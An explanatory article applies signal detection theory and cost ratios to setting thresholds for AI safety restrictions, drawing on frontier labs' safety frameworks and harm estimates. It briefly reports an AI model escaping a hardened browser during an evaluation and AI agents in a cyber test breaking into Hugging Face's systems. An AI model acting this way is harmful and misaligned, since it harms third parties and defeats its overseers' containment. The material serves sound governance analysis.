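# Setting and combining triggers for stronger AI restrictions when false alarms and misses cost different amounts

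## What an escalation trigger is and the two ways it can fail

An escalation trigger is a rule, fixed in advance, that ties a reading on one or more indicators to a stronger restriction or safeguard. An indicator is something measurable that people take as a sign of danger, such as a test score, an incident or a capital ratio. The threshold is the indicator value at which the trigger fires, and the response is the restriction or safeguard that must follow. A series of thresholds with increasingly severe responses is a ladder, and each step is a rung. US banking law has contained escalation triggers since 1991, and since 2023 the companies that build the most capable AI systems have written them into their safety policies.

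Bank regulation is the simpler example. A bank's capital is, roughly, the part of its funding that belongs to its owners and absorbs losses first. Prompt corrective action (PCA), a US rule from 1991, requires stronger action against a bank as its capital ratios fall. Supervisors compare the bank's capital with its assets, weighted by risk. If this total capital ratio drops below 8 percent, the bank must submit a plan for rebuilding its capital, and lower thresholds bring harsher measures.

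The AI example is OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a policy that dates from December 2023 and has two capability levels. If a model reaches "High" capability in a dangerous field, OpenAI does not release it until safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk. If it reaches "Critical", safeguards must also cover its development, whether or not a release is planned. A model counts as Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a high-level goal.

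On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in a coming model, Astra. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the tests that followed. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in its training data, staff built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. On that test, Astra found and used two unreported flaws. In an expert-led assessment, it also broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the machine underneath. By September 1, OpenAI had concluded that Astra was past the Critical threshold.

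The two examples differ in how much judgment they require. A capital ratio of 7.9 percent is clearly below 8 percent, although people can and do argue about how the bank computed it. With "many well-protected systems," someone has to judge whether the test results fit the description. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic, the developer of Claude, acknowledges that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will settle whether a model has passed a threshold. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the safety policies of twelve AI companies against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it will tolerate, and many thresholds relied on words like "severe" with no measurable condition attached. Vague thresholds weaken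 a trigger because they let people decide what a reading means after they have seen it, which fixing the rule beforehand is meant to prevent.

Responses also vary in firmness. Stelling and colleagues want each threshold on a risk indicator paired with a threshold on a control indicator, which measures how well the safeguards work, and a pause if the safeguards cannot meet that threshold. Anthropic's first policy was similar. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level. The current version instead lists, beside each capability threshold, what Anthropic plans to do itself and what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

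### Four outcomes

A trigger either fires or stays silent, and the danger is either there or not. That gives four possible outcomes.

| | Danger present | Danger absent |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger fires | Hit | False alarm |
| Trigger stays silent | Miss | Correct silence |

A false alarm stalls useful work, while a miss may allow irreversible harm. The cost ratio is the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm.

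Three rates describe how often the outcomes occur, and they are easy to confuse because each is a share of a different group of cases. The hit rate is the share of dangerous cases in which the trigger fires. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases in which it fires. This differs from the share of alarms that turn out to be false, which can be far higher. The base rate is the share of all cases that are dangerous, before anyone reads an indicator.

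These rates can't be interpreted until "dangerous" is defined. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared the leading companies' cyber thresholds and found that OpenAI's are based on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's is based on how much additional harm to expect from it. A model can therefore meet OpenAI's High threshold without meeting Google DeepMind's. If a trigger fires on a model that can attack well-defended networks but that no attacker will ever get to use, it is a hit when "dangerous" refers to capability and a false alarm when it refers to expected harm. Some disagreements about whether a company overreacted probably come from using different definitions of "dangerous".

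### A better indicator or a different threshold

Signal detection theory separates two properties of a trigger that people often confuse in debates: how well the indicator distinguishes dangerous cases from harmless ones, and where the threshold is set.

If many AI models take a danger test, their scores might form two overlapping clusters, with the dangerous models averaging higher than the harmless ones. Discriminability, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread. The trigger goes off for any score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more dangerous models but also flags more harmless ones, and raising it does the opposite. Only a better indicator, one that separates the clusters further, can reduce both misses and false alarms.

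*Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) discusses the same confusion in psychology studies where people watch a display for rare targets and catch fewer of them over time. The decline can occur because watchers lose sensitivity or because they become more reluctant to report a target, but researchers commonly assumed it was a loss of sensitivity. The false-alarm rate distinguishes the two explanations, because it rises when sensitivity drops and falls when watchers become more reluctant. If false alarms were close to zero from the start, researchers can't tell from the data which explanation is right.

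The same caution applies to any claim that an AI test "catches 90 percent of dangerous models". A trigger that fires on every model catches 100 percent. One needs both rates, and from both one can compute discriminability. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, a psychology paper, gives the standard formula for the simple case in which both clusters are bell curves of equal width:

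d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A hit rate of 90 percent converts to +1.28 and a false-alarm rate of 10 percent to −1.28, so a trigger with those rates has a d′ of about 2.56. Without a better test, lowering the false-alarm rate to 1 percent reduces the hit rate to about 59 percent. Raising the hit rate to 99 percent instead increases the false-alarm rate to about 41 percent.

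### Why most alarms can be false

A trigger with a 90 percent hit rate and a 10 percent false-alarm rate can still produce mostly false alarms when few models are dangerous. If 10 of 1,000 models are dangerous, a base rate of 1 percent, the trigger fires on 9 of them and on 99 of the 990 harmless ones. Only 9 of the 108 alarms are correct, so a model that sets off the trigger has about an 8 percent chance of being dangerous.

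False alarms outnumber correct ones in this example because harmless models outnumber dangerous ones by 99 to 1, not because the test is faulty. With that ratio, a small share of the harmless models can easily be more than a large share of the dangerous ones. If 100 of the 1,000 models were dangerous, the same trigger would fire on 90 dangerous models and 90 harmless ones, so half of its alarms would be correct.

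The trigger is still useful at the lower base rate. The likelihood ratio of a reading is how many times more probable that reading is when the danger is present than when it is absent. For an alarm here, the ratio is 90 percent divided by 10 percent, or 9, so an alarm multiplies the odds of danger by 9, from 1 to 99 up to 1 to 11. The absence of an alarm is also informative, since only one of the 892 models that don't set off the trigger is dangerous. It may be worth taking a closer look at 108 models to catch nine of the ten dangerous ones, but needlessly halting 99 models for a year is a serious matter.

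The table compares the results of different choices for the same 1,000 models. The first three rows use the same indicator with different thresholds, and the last uses a better indicator, with a d′ of 3.5. The counts are expected averages, so they need not be whole numbers.

| Trigger | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Hits (of 10 dangerous) | False alarms (of 990 harmless) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | 99% | 41% | 9.9 | about 400 |
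| Middle threshold | 90% | 10% | 9 | 99 |
| High threshold | 59% | 1% | 5.9 | about 10 |
| Better indicator | 96% | 4% | 9.6 | about 40 |

Even with the better indicator, four alarms in five are false. Alarms are most likely to be correct at the high threshold, but it misses four dangerous models in ten. The best row depends on both the cost ratio and the base rate, and signal detection theory has a formula that calculates the best threshold from them. Both are hard to estimate for AI. There are fewer than 1,000 frontier models to count, and nobody knows what share of the next ten will be dangerous.

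### The kinds of AI trigger now in use

AI triggers differ mainly in what they measure. Compute thresholds measure the computation used in training. The EU AI Act classes general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations as posing systemic risk and puts stricter duties on their providers (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*). Capability thresholds measure what a model can do. Examples are OpenAI's Critical level and Anthropic's threshold for models that would significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. Risk thresholds are based on the estimated likelihood and severity of harm. Among the large AI companies, Google DeepMind's cyber threshold comes closest to this type, since it refers to additional expected harm "at severe scale", but it gives no number. Incident triggers are based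 on something that has already happened, such as an alert from the system that monitors OpenAI's models during training.

A trigger differs from an ordinary decision because the response is set in advance. In 2026, AI agents taking part in one of OpenAI's cyber evaluations broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then decided to pause some of its training for two weeks. The monitoring rule in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) is a trigger in the strict sense. When the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the responsible teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the flag is a false positive.

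Capability thresholds are the most common kind, according to *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. The brief describes them as a compromise between what is easy to measure and what matters. Compute is easy to measure, but a compute threshold produces both misses and false alarms, because some small models have dangerous abilities and some large ones are harmless. Risk is what people ultimately care about, but it is very hard to estimate for a technology with so little accident history. US aviation regulators can require that failures which would prevent a safe landing occur no more than once in a billion flight hours because they have the records to check. Koessler and colleagues would therefore use compute as a first filter, capability as the main trigger, and estimated risk as a guide to setting the capability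 thresholds.

Legislators have begun to set numerical thresholds for harm. According to Anterola and colleagues, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define a catastrophic risk as one that materially contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. SB 53 also requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and sets fines of up to $1 million for violating them, but Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what would count as a violation.

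One recent trigger fits none of these kinds neatly, because its indicator is the pace of progress. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold that applies if the company observes or expects AI research moving twice as fast as it otherwise would, plausibly because AI is doing much of the work. Anthropic declared the threshold met on November 10, 2026, a day after judging, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model did not meet it. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the company based the declaration on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models.

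## Setting one threshold from the costs of the two errors

*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) traces signal detection theory's formula for the best threshold to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox in 1954. Commercial weather forecasters were using the formula by the mid-1970s, but it remained little known in most other fields.

In a hypothetical example, an AI company gives every new model a danger test and restricts any model that sets off the trigger. The scores of harmless and dangerous models form bell curves centered on 0 and 2, respectively, each with a standard deviation of 1, so d′ is 2. The base rate of dangerous models is 5 percent, so there are 19 harmless models for every dangerous one. This is a good test by the standards of other fields. *Enhancing Aviation Security Through the Use of Signal Detection Theory* (Scurich, John and Burns,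 2022) reports that common diagnostic tests typically have a d′ between 1 and 2 and rarely reach 3.

### Deriving the rule

Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, given its score. The principle, stated in Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001), is to choose the option with the lowest expected cost.

Restricting the model is a mistake only if the model is harmless, which has probability 1 − p. The expected cost of that mistake is (1 − p) × F. Here F is the extra cost of a false alarm: what it costs to restrict a harmless model, over and above leaving it alone. Leaving the model alone is a mistake only if the model is dangerous, so the expected cost is p × M, where M is the extra cost of a miss. Restricting is the cheaper option when

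p × M > (1 − p) × F

Dividing both sides by (1 − p) × M leaves the odds of danger, p / (1 − p), on the left and F / M on the right. F / M is 1 divided by the cost ratio. Converting the odds back to a probability gives the rule in its simplest form:

restrict when p > 1 / (1 + cost ratio)

Medical researchers use this relation both to set a threshold from the costs of the two errors and to infer those costs from a threshold. According to *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a man who would accept a biopsy at a 20 percent risk of prostate cancer, but not below it, regards a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. In a mammography example from Swets and colleagues, lowering the action threshold from a 5 percent to a 2 percent probability of cancer finds 15 more of every 100 cancers and flags 30 more of every 100 healthy women. By the formula, a doctor who chooses 5 percent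 treats a miss as 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and one who chooses 2 percent treats it as 49 times as bad.

A danger test produces a score and not a probability, so one more step is necessary. Before the test the odds of danger are P(dangerous) / P(harmless), and the score multiplies them by its likelihood ratio. Substituting the product into the rule and rearranging gives the formula for the trigger:

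fire when the likelihood ratio > [P(harmless) / P(dangerous)] × [F / M]

Suppose a miss costs 100 times as much as a false alarm. The likelihood ratio then has to exceed 19 × 1/100, or 0.19. For these two bell curves, the likelihood ratio of a score x is the height of the dangerous curve at x divided by the height of the harmless one, which is e^(2x − 2). This ratio passes 0.19 at a score of 0.17, so the best threshold is 0.17.

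With the threshold at 0.17, the hit rate is 97 percent and the false-alarm rate is 43 percent. Among 1,000 models, the trigger fires on 48 of the 50 dangerous ones and 411 of the 950 harmless ones, so about nine in ten alarms are false. A score of exactly 0.17 is evidence that a model is harmless, since harmless models are about five times as likely as dangerous ones to get that score. But a model with that score still has a 1 percent chance of being dangerous, which is enough to justify restricting it when the cost ratio is 100.

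No other threshold on the same test gives a lower total cost, even though 411 false alarms make this trigger look broken. If each false alarm costs one unit, the false alarms cost 411 units and the 1.7 expected misses cost 168, for a total of 579. Raising the threshold to 1 would cut the false alarms to 151 but let about eight dangerous models through, raising the total to 944. That is barely less than the 950 units it would cost to restrict all 1,000 models without testing them.

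If the two errors cost the same, the best threshold rises to 2.47. The trigger then misses 68 percent of the dangerous models, but it is still optimal because with equal costs the formula minimizes the number of errors. About 96 percent of its decisions are correct, but a trigger that never fired would get 95 percent right, so accuracy is nearly useless as a measure when danger is rare.

The rule also determines how reassuring a clean test result has to be. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) derives the strength of evidence that AI safety tests need from the losses and the prior odds. In the example, clearing a model requires a likelihood ratio below 0.19. Kaur calculates that if a dangerous model produces harmful output once in 1,000 prompts and an acceptable model does so half as often, a clean result on 520 prompts has a likelihood ratio of 0.77. That would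 leave the chance of danger at about 4 percent, four times the threshold.

### The ROC curve

Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold produces the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve runs from the lower left corner, where the threshold is so high that the trigger never fires, to the upper right, where it is so low that the trigger always fires. A larger d′ makes the curve bow further toward the upper left corner, where a perfect test would catch every danger without a false alarm. When d′ is 0, the curve is a straight diagonal line, because the hit rate always equals the false-alarm rate.

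The slope of the curve is how many percentage points of hit rate the company gains for each extra point of false-alarm rate when it lowers the threshold slightly. The increase in hit rate depends on the share of dangerous models that score at the threshold, and the increase in false-alarm rate depends on the share of harmless models that do. The slope at any point therefore equals the likelihood ratio of a score at that threshold.

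Lowering the threshold is worthwhile as long as the extra hits prevent more cost than the extra false alarms add. With a cost ratio of 100 and 19 harmless models per dangerous one, one point of hit rate is worth 100/19, or about 5.3, points of false-alarm rate. The curve flattens toward the upper right, so the company should keep lowering the threshold until another point of false-alarm rate adds only 0.19 points of hit rate, the same figure as in the derivation. On a graph, all combinations of the two rates with the same total cost lie on a straight line of slope 0.19, and the best threshold is where the lowest-cost line just touches the curve.

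A popular shortcut is to pick the point nearest the upper left corner. Scurich and colleagues recommend this in general in their primer, although the formula they use later gives that point only in a special case. In the example, the nearest point is at a score of 1, which is the best threshold only if the cost ratio is 19. With a cost ratio of 100, that threshold barely improves on restricting everything.

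If nobody sets a threshold, people choose their own. In the 1970s the US Air Force took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases and asked technicians to find the cracks. Swets and colleagues plotted one ROC point for each of the 121 technicians who used ultrasound and the 133 who used eddy currents. The false-alarm rates ran from 0 to almost 100 percent. Some of the scatter reflects differences in skill, which also varied widely from base to base, but some technicians flagged nearly every specimen and others almost none.

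### From one threshold to a ladder

For the two bell curves in the example, solving the formula for the score gives

threshold = 1 + ½ × ln(19 / cost ratio)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Because of the logarithm, each tenfold increase in the cost ratio lowers the threshold by the same amount, ½ × ln(10), or 1.15.

| Cost ratio | Threshold | Fires when the chance of danger exceeds | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Share of alarms that are false |
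|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.47 | 50% | 32% | 0.7% | 29% |
| 10 | 1.32 | 9% | 75% | 9% | 70% |
| 100 | 0.17 | 1% | 97% | 43% | 89% |
| 1,000 | −0.98 | 0.1% | 99.9% | 84% | 94% |

Two people who disagree tenfold about how bad a catastrophe would be are therefore only 1.15 standard deviations apart on the threshold. This is some comfort, but less than it seems. Between cost ratios of 10 and 100, the false-alarm rate goes from 9 to 43 percent, which a developer would certainly notice. The step also grows as the test gets worse. In general the threshold is

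d′/2 + (1/d′) × ln([P(harmless) / P(dangerous)] / cost ratio)

so with a d′ of 1 each tenfold change moves it by 2.3 standard deviations, and with a d′ of 0.5 by 4.6. Good tests make disagreements about costs matter less.

The table can also be used to set separate thresholds for milder and stronger responses. The cost ratio depends on both the danger and the response, because F is the cost of imposing that response on a harmless model and M is the harm it would have prevented in a dangerous one. Suppose closer monitoring costs 1 unit and would prevent 1,000 units of harm from a dangerous model. Halting deployment as well costs another 1,000 units and would prevent a further 10,000. Monitoring has a cost ratio of 1,000 and should start at a score of −0.98, while the halt has a cost ratio of 10 and should start at 1.32. A model that scores 0.5 should therefore be monitored more closely but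 stay in use.

The same score can thus be far above the right threshold for one response and far below it for another. Criticizing a threshold as too low is therefore incomplete without specifying what happens when the trigger fires. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for monitoring alerts would be extreme as a rule for abandoning a model, but it may well be reasonable for a short pause, which causes little disruption.

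A low cost alone does not justify a low threshold, though. If monitoring would prevent only half a unit of harm, its cost ratio is 0.5, and its threshold should be higher than any in the table. A stronger restriction is also justified only by the extra harm it prevents beyond the weaker ones, so no threshold would justify a halt that prevents no more harm than good monitoring.

The threshold depends on the costs of the two errors, so it should change when those costs change. *Removable Defects* (2026), a paper on deliberately limited systems, calls the threshold for escalating a decision "an economic quantity, not an engineering constant". On this view, a system is badly built if nobody can reset its threshold as the stakes rise.

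### When the test result should not matter

Some cost ratios are so lopsided that the best decision is the same whatever the test shows. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, builds a model of AI regulation around this possibility. A regulator has to restrict an AI innovation or let it spread, with imperfect evidence about whether it is harmful. The regulator's best threshold follows the formula above, with the extra costs F and M written out as differences between the four outcomes:

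likelihood ratio at the threshold = [P(harmless) / P(harmful)] × [(cost of a false alarm − cost of correct silence) / (cost of a miss − cost of a hit)]

Kaivanto's cost ratio is the last bracket, a false alarm over a miss, so the figures below are its inverse. If a restriction creates a hazard of its own, the hazard adds to the cost of a false alarm, so F grows. It also adds to the cost of a hit, which is subtracted from the cost of a miss, so M shrinks. Both changes raise the threshold.

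As the cost of a miss grows relative to that of a false alarm, the best point on the ROC curve moves toward the upper right corner, where the regulator restricts the innovation whatever the test shows. As the relative cost of a miss falls, the best point moves toward the lower left corner, where the regulator permits the innovation whatever the test shows. Kaivanto calls these corner solutions and identifies them with moderate versions of the precautionary principle and its pro-innovation rival, respectively. Kaivanto interprets the range between the corners as "wait-and-monitor", but in the formula a threshold in that range means only that the decision should depend on the test result.

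The best point reaches a corner only when one of the errors has an infinite cost, as it would for a person who would accept no economic gain in exchange for the extinction of a species. Kaivanto therefore treats any point within a small distance of a corner as a corner solution, and uses a distance of 0.004 in the illustrations. The next table applies that distance to the example with its 5 percent base rate and varies the quality of the test.

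| d′ | Permit whatever the test shows if the cost ratio is below | Restrict whatever the test shows if the cost ratio is above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.013 | 28,000 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 440 |
| 0.5 | 4.4 | 81 |
| 0 | 19 | 19 |

With the original test, a miss would have to cost 28,000 times as much as a false alarm before the regulator could restrict every model regardless of its score. If the test's d′ falls to 0.5, a ratio of 81 is enough. So at a cost ratio of 100, the regulator should use the original test but restrict every model if it has only the weaker one. A weaker test does not always favor restriction, because at a cost ratio of 3 the same decline leads to permitting every model.

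When d′ is 0, the middle range disappears. Every score has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the formula compares 1 with 19 divided by the cost ratio. The regulator should restrict everything if a miss costs more than 19 times as much as a false alarm, and restrict nothing if it costs less. Kaivanto uses this case to explain polarization. People who do not trust the science behind a test treat its d′ as 0, whatever its true value. Each of them then favors restricting everything or nothing, depending on their own view of the costs, so a small difference in those views can lead one person to support a ban and another to oppose any restriction.

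Kaivanto also uses the model to rank possible interventions by cost ratio. If the regulator should impose one intervention whatever the test shows, the same is true of every intervention with a higher cost ratio, and the regulator can then choose the best of these by comparing their costs and benefits. Combinations need their own cost estimates, because two restrictions together may cost more or less than the sum of their separate costs.

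Regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials of limited scale and length, fit the model too. Their limits keep the possible harm small, so the cost ratio stays in the range where evidence can change the decision while regulators learn more. Kaivanto doubts that this can work for general-purpose AI models, though, because they have so many possible uses and misuses that nobody can list the interventions and assign costs to the errors. This objection applies to the whole method, at least for the models that most AI triggers cover.

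### Capping one error rate instead

An older approach sets the threshold without using the costs of the errors or the base rate. In 1933, the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved which rule gives the highest hit rate for a given false-alarm rate. The user fixes the largest tolerable rate for one error and accepts whatever rate results for the other. For the two bell curves, the rule is again a single threshold on the score.

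Capping the false-alarm rate at 5 percent puts the threshold at 1.64, and the trigger misses 36 percent of dangerous models. Capping the miss rate at 1 percent puts the threshold at −0.33, and the trigger fires on 63 percent of harmless ones. With a weaker test, the same cap causes more of the other error. Scurich and colleagues calculate that, with a d′ of 1, holding the dangerous error to 10 percent means making the other error in about 60 percent of cases, and holding it to 1 percent raises that to about 90 percent.

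A cap on alarms or misses suits some situations well. If a safety team can investigate only 50 alarms a year, its staffing sets the cap. A legislature may also find it easier to agree that a trigger should miss no more than one danger in a hundred than to agree on the cost of a catastrophe.

A cap on false alarms still implies a cost ratio, even if the person choosing the cap never calculates it. The 5 percent cap puts the threshold at a score of 1.64, where the likelihood ratio is 3.6. With 19 harmless models per dangerous one, that threshold is best only if a miss costs about five times as much as a false alarm. Few people who worry about AI catastrophes would accept that figure. The 1 percent cap on misses implies a ratio of about 270. The implied ratios also depend on the base rate. If 0.5 percent of models were dangerous instead of 5 percent, the same 5 percent cap on false alarms would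 imply a ratio of 55.

The 5 percent cap on false alarms that is standard in science shows how such a limit can stop reflecting the costs of errors. As Kaivanto recounts, Neyman and Pearson originally left investigators to balance the two errors to suit the problem. The statistician Ronald Fisher had already recommended 5 percent as a convenient level and printed tables for it, and researchers adopted it by habit.

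### If nobody knows the base rate or the costs

The base rate and the costs in the formula are guesses, and Kaivanto expects opposing interest groups to contest every cost figure. To see how much a wrong guess matters, suppose the company in the example sets its threshold at 0.17 because it believes the cost ratio is 100, but the true ratio is different. The table shows the total cost per 1,000 models, in units of one false alarm.

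| True cost ratio | Threshold at 0.17 | Best threshold | Restrict every model | Restrict none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 428 | 213 | 950 | 500 |
| 30 | 461 | 374 | 950 | 1,500 |
| 100 | 579 | 579 | 950 | 5,000 |
| 300 | 915 | 746 | 950 | 15,000 |
| 1,000 | 2,091 | 867 | 950 | 50,000 |

Misjudging the cost ratio by about a factor of three in either direction raises the total cost by a little under a quarter, but the company's trigger still does better than restricting every model or none. An error of a factor of ten is more serious. If the true ratio is 10, the total cost is twice what it needed to be. If the true ratio is 1,000, the total is more than twice the cost of restricting every model, so the company would have done better to skip the test and restrict them all.

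Mistakes about the base rate work the same way, because the formula uses only the product of the odds of danger and the cost ratio. With the cost ratio held at 100, the best threshold is 1.34 if 0.5 percent of models are dangerous and −1.30 if half of them are. Someone who underestimates the odds of danger tenfold and overestimates the cost of a miss tenfold still gets the right threshold. Two people can agree on a threshold while disagreeing about both inputs, so agreement may be easier than it looks.

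The decision to restrict depends on both how likely a danger is and how much harm each error would do, so neither a low probability nor the lives at stake can settle it alone. In aircraft wing inspections, for example, a missed crack can kill everyone on board, while a false alarm costs money, which argues for a low threshold. But Swets and colleagues point out that cracks are so rare that even a moderate or strict threshold tends to produce more false alarms than airlines can handle.

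HIV screening shows why one fixed threshold can't suit groups with different error costs and base rates. Manufacturers set the thresholds of early tests for donated blood, where a false alarm wastes a pint of blood. Clinics then used the same thresholds to diagnose people, for whom a false alarm means more tests and a bad fright. The base rates differed even more, from about 30 infections per 100,000 among low-risk donors to 45,000 per 100,000 at methadone clinics. Swets and colleagues calculate that if the costs had been the same everywhere, the best likelihood ratio for the threshold would have ranged from about 3,000 for the donors to nearly 1 for the clinics.

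These test makers had the data to do better. AI developers mostly don't, but they can show how their threshold depends on their assumptions. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), a study of kidney allocation, fixes seven cost ratios in advance, from 0.1 to 9, and reports results for all of them. An AI company could use a wider range and publish the threshold for each combination of cost ratio and base rate before it sees any scores. Critics could then dispute a particular number, such as a cost ratio of 10 where they would use 1,000. They might argue that the costs of delay multiply while those of early action only add up, which *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) suggests can happen in tightly connected systems.

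## What false alarms and misses cost in AI

Anyone setting a cost ratio, whether 10 or 1,000, first has to decide which consequences to count. A miss causes direct harm and, if that harm is irreversible, removes the chance to decide later with better evidence. A false alarm delays benefits, lets less careful developers gain ground, and may weaken the response to the next alarm.

### Putting a number on the direct harm

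In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues tried to translate the AI companies' thresholds into expected harm per year. For each way in which attackers might use a model, they multiply three numbers:

expected harm = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success

They do this with and without the AI and add up the differences.

For cyberattacks, they start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide this sum among ten kinds of attack, from phishing to the compromise of a whole country's systems, and estimate how much public access to Claude Mythos Preview would add. Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts. For ransomware attacks on large companies, they assume 50,000 attempts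 a year without AI and 10 percent more with it. If 60 percent of the 5,000 extra attempts succeed, as in the simulation, and each success costs $4 million, the extra harm is $12 billion a year.

The total for all ten kinds is $67.9 billion a year. Anterola and colleagues compare it with the $1 billion threshold for catastrophe in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The comparison is loose because SB 53's threshold applies to a single incident, while most of the $67.9 billion comes from many small ones.

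The estimate depends heavily on who can use the model.

| Access to the model | Added harm per year |
|---|---|
| Anyone can download it | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone can use it online | $67.9 billion |
| Anyone can use it online, with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Only vetted customers can use it | $0.32 billion |
| Only the company's staff can use it | under $0.01 billion |

To keep the added harm below $1 billion, safeguards would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5 percent of what public release gives them.

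Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that these numbers are rough. The differences between the rows are their own guesses, and they chose the ten-way split to add up to $500 billion. Two ways of estimating how often a network attack succeeds gave them 60 percent and 8.4 percent. They also leave out the help that AI gives defenders. They firmly defend only the conclusion that public access to such a model adds more than $1 billion of harm a year. That holds at the low end of the range for cybercrime, where the total is $13.6 billion. It also holds for the central estimate if defenders' AI cancels out all the added low-skill crime, which leaves about $18 billion.

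A more serious problem for setting a threshold is that the total depends only weakly on the ability that the companies' thresholds describe. Low-skill crime such as phishing and email fraud accounts for about $50 billion of the $67.9 billion. By the same calculation, a model that never completed the simulated attack would still add $49.9 billion, so a trigger set at $1 billion would fire on it too. The lowest threshold that Anterola and colleagues propose fires when a model's rate of completing the simulated attack is reliably above zero, and doesn't use the dollar figures.

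The method produces no number for biological weapons, because sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that there are no data on attempts, success rates or casualties, and nobody can check an estimate against events. Experts could instead estimate an attacker's chance of getting through each stage, from choosing an agent to spreading it, and multiply the chances together. AI models currently help most with planning and much less with the stages that require materials and laboratory skill. If the chance of passing those stages is tiny, doubling the chance of a good plan still leaves the overall chance tiny. Anterola and colleagues regard this reassurance as temporary, because laboratory automation and biological design tools are already weakening the physical barriers. A usable trigger would need expert estimates of how much AI helps at the hardest stages, and these don't exist yet. The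 companies' thresholds are also about mass-casualty attacks, so a trigger based on them could fail to fire for an attack many times larger than the same laws' other marker of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

Even in cybersecurity, Anterola and colleagues estimate only one side of the cost ratio, the harm that a restriction would prevent. On the central figures, limiting Mythos to vetted customers would prevent about $67.6 billion of harm a year. The restriction would be worthwhile unless it cost more than that, for example by keeping the model from people who would use it to fix software flaws.

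### Losing the chance to decide later

A company that publishes a model for anyone to download cannot take it back. The economists Arrow and Fisher analyzed this kind of choice in 1974, in a paper about wilderness that Kaivanto summarizes. Their argument has four premises:

1. One option is irreversible and the other is not. Developers can build on preserved land later, but nobody can turn a built-up valley back into wilderness.
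2. Society does not yet know how much preservation is worth.
3. It will learn more as time passes.
4. It can decide again once it has learned.

Preserving the land therefore has value beyond today's best estimate of its benefits, because society can still use what it learns later. Economists call this extra value quasi-option value. Developing the land now would destroy that value, so the loss counts against doing it.

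Waiting to learn whether a model is dangerous can be much better than publishing it now. Suppose publishing a model would bring 10 units of benefit, but there is an 8 percent chance that it is dangerous and will do 100 units of harm. Publishing now is worth 10 − 8 = 2 units on average, which is better than never publishing. Now suppose a year of research would show whether the model is dangerous, and the delay would use up 1 unit of the benefit. The company would then have a 92 percent chance of finding the model harmless, publishing it and gaining 9 units, so waiting is worth about 8.3 units on average. That is about four times the value of publishing now, and waiting remains better unless the delay uses up more than about 7.8 of the 10 units.

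Waiting loses its advantage without these premises. If the research would reveal nothing, waiting would be worth only 1 unit and the company should publish now. If the company could withdraw a dangerous model after a net loss of 5 units, publishing now would be worth 8.8 units, more than waiting. The argument for waiting is therefore strongest for models that people can download. It is weaker for a model on the company's own servers, which the company can switch off, although that would not undo an attack that has already happened.

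Wrongly permitting a harmful activity forfeits the chance to decide later with a better test, and Kaivanto adds the value of that lost option to the cost of a miss. If nobody expects a better test soon, the added cost is zero.

Gollier and co-authors extended the argument in 2000 to harm that builds up gradually, as pollution does. In their model, today's consumption adds to a stock of harmful substances that society can't remove, and society learns later how dangerous the stock is. According to Kaivanto's summary, they needed further conditions to guarantee that greater scientific uncertainty justifies stricter early limits. One is that people's prudence, their tendency to save more when the future becomes riskier, is at least twice as strong as their aversion to risk. Another restricts the kinds of risk involved. Without such conditions, the prospect of learning more can justify looser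 early limits, since people who expect to manage a problem better later have less reason to hold back now.

### What a false alarm costs

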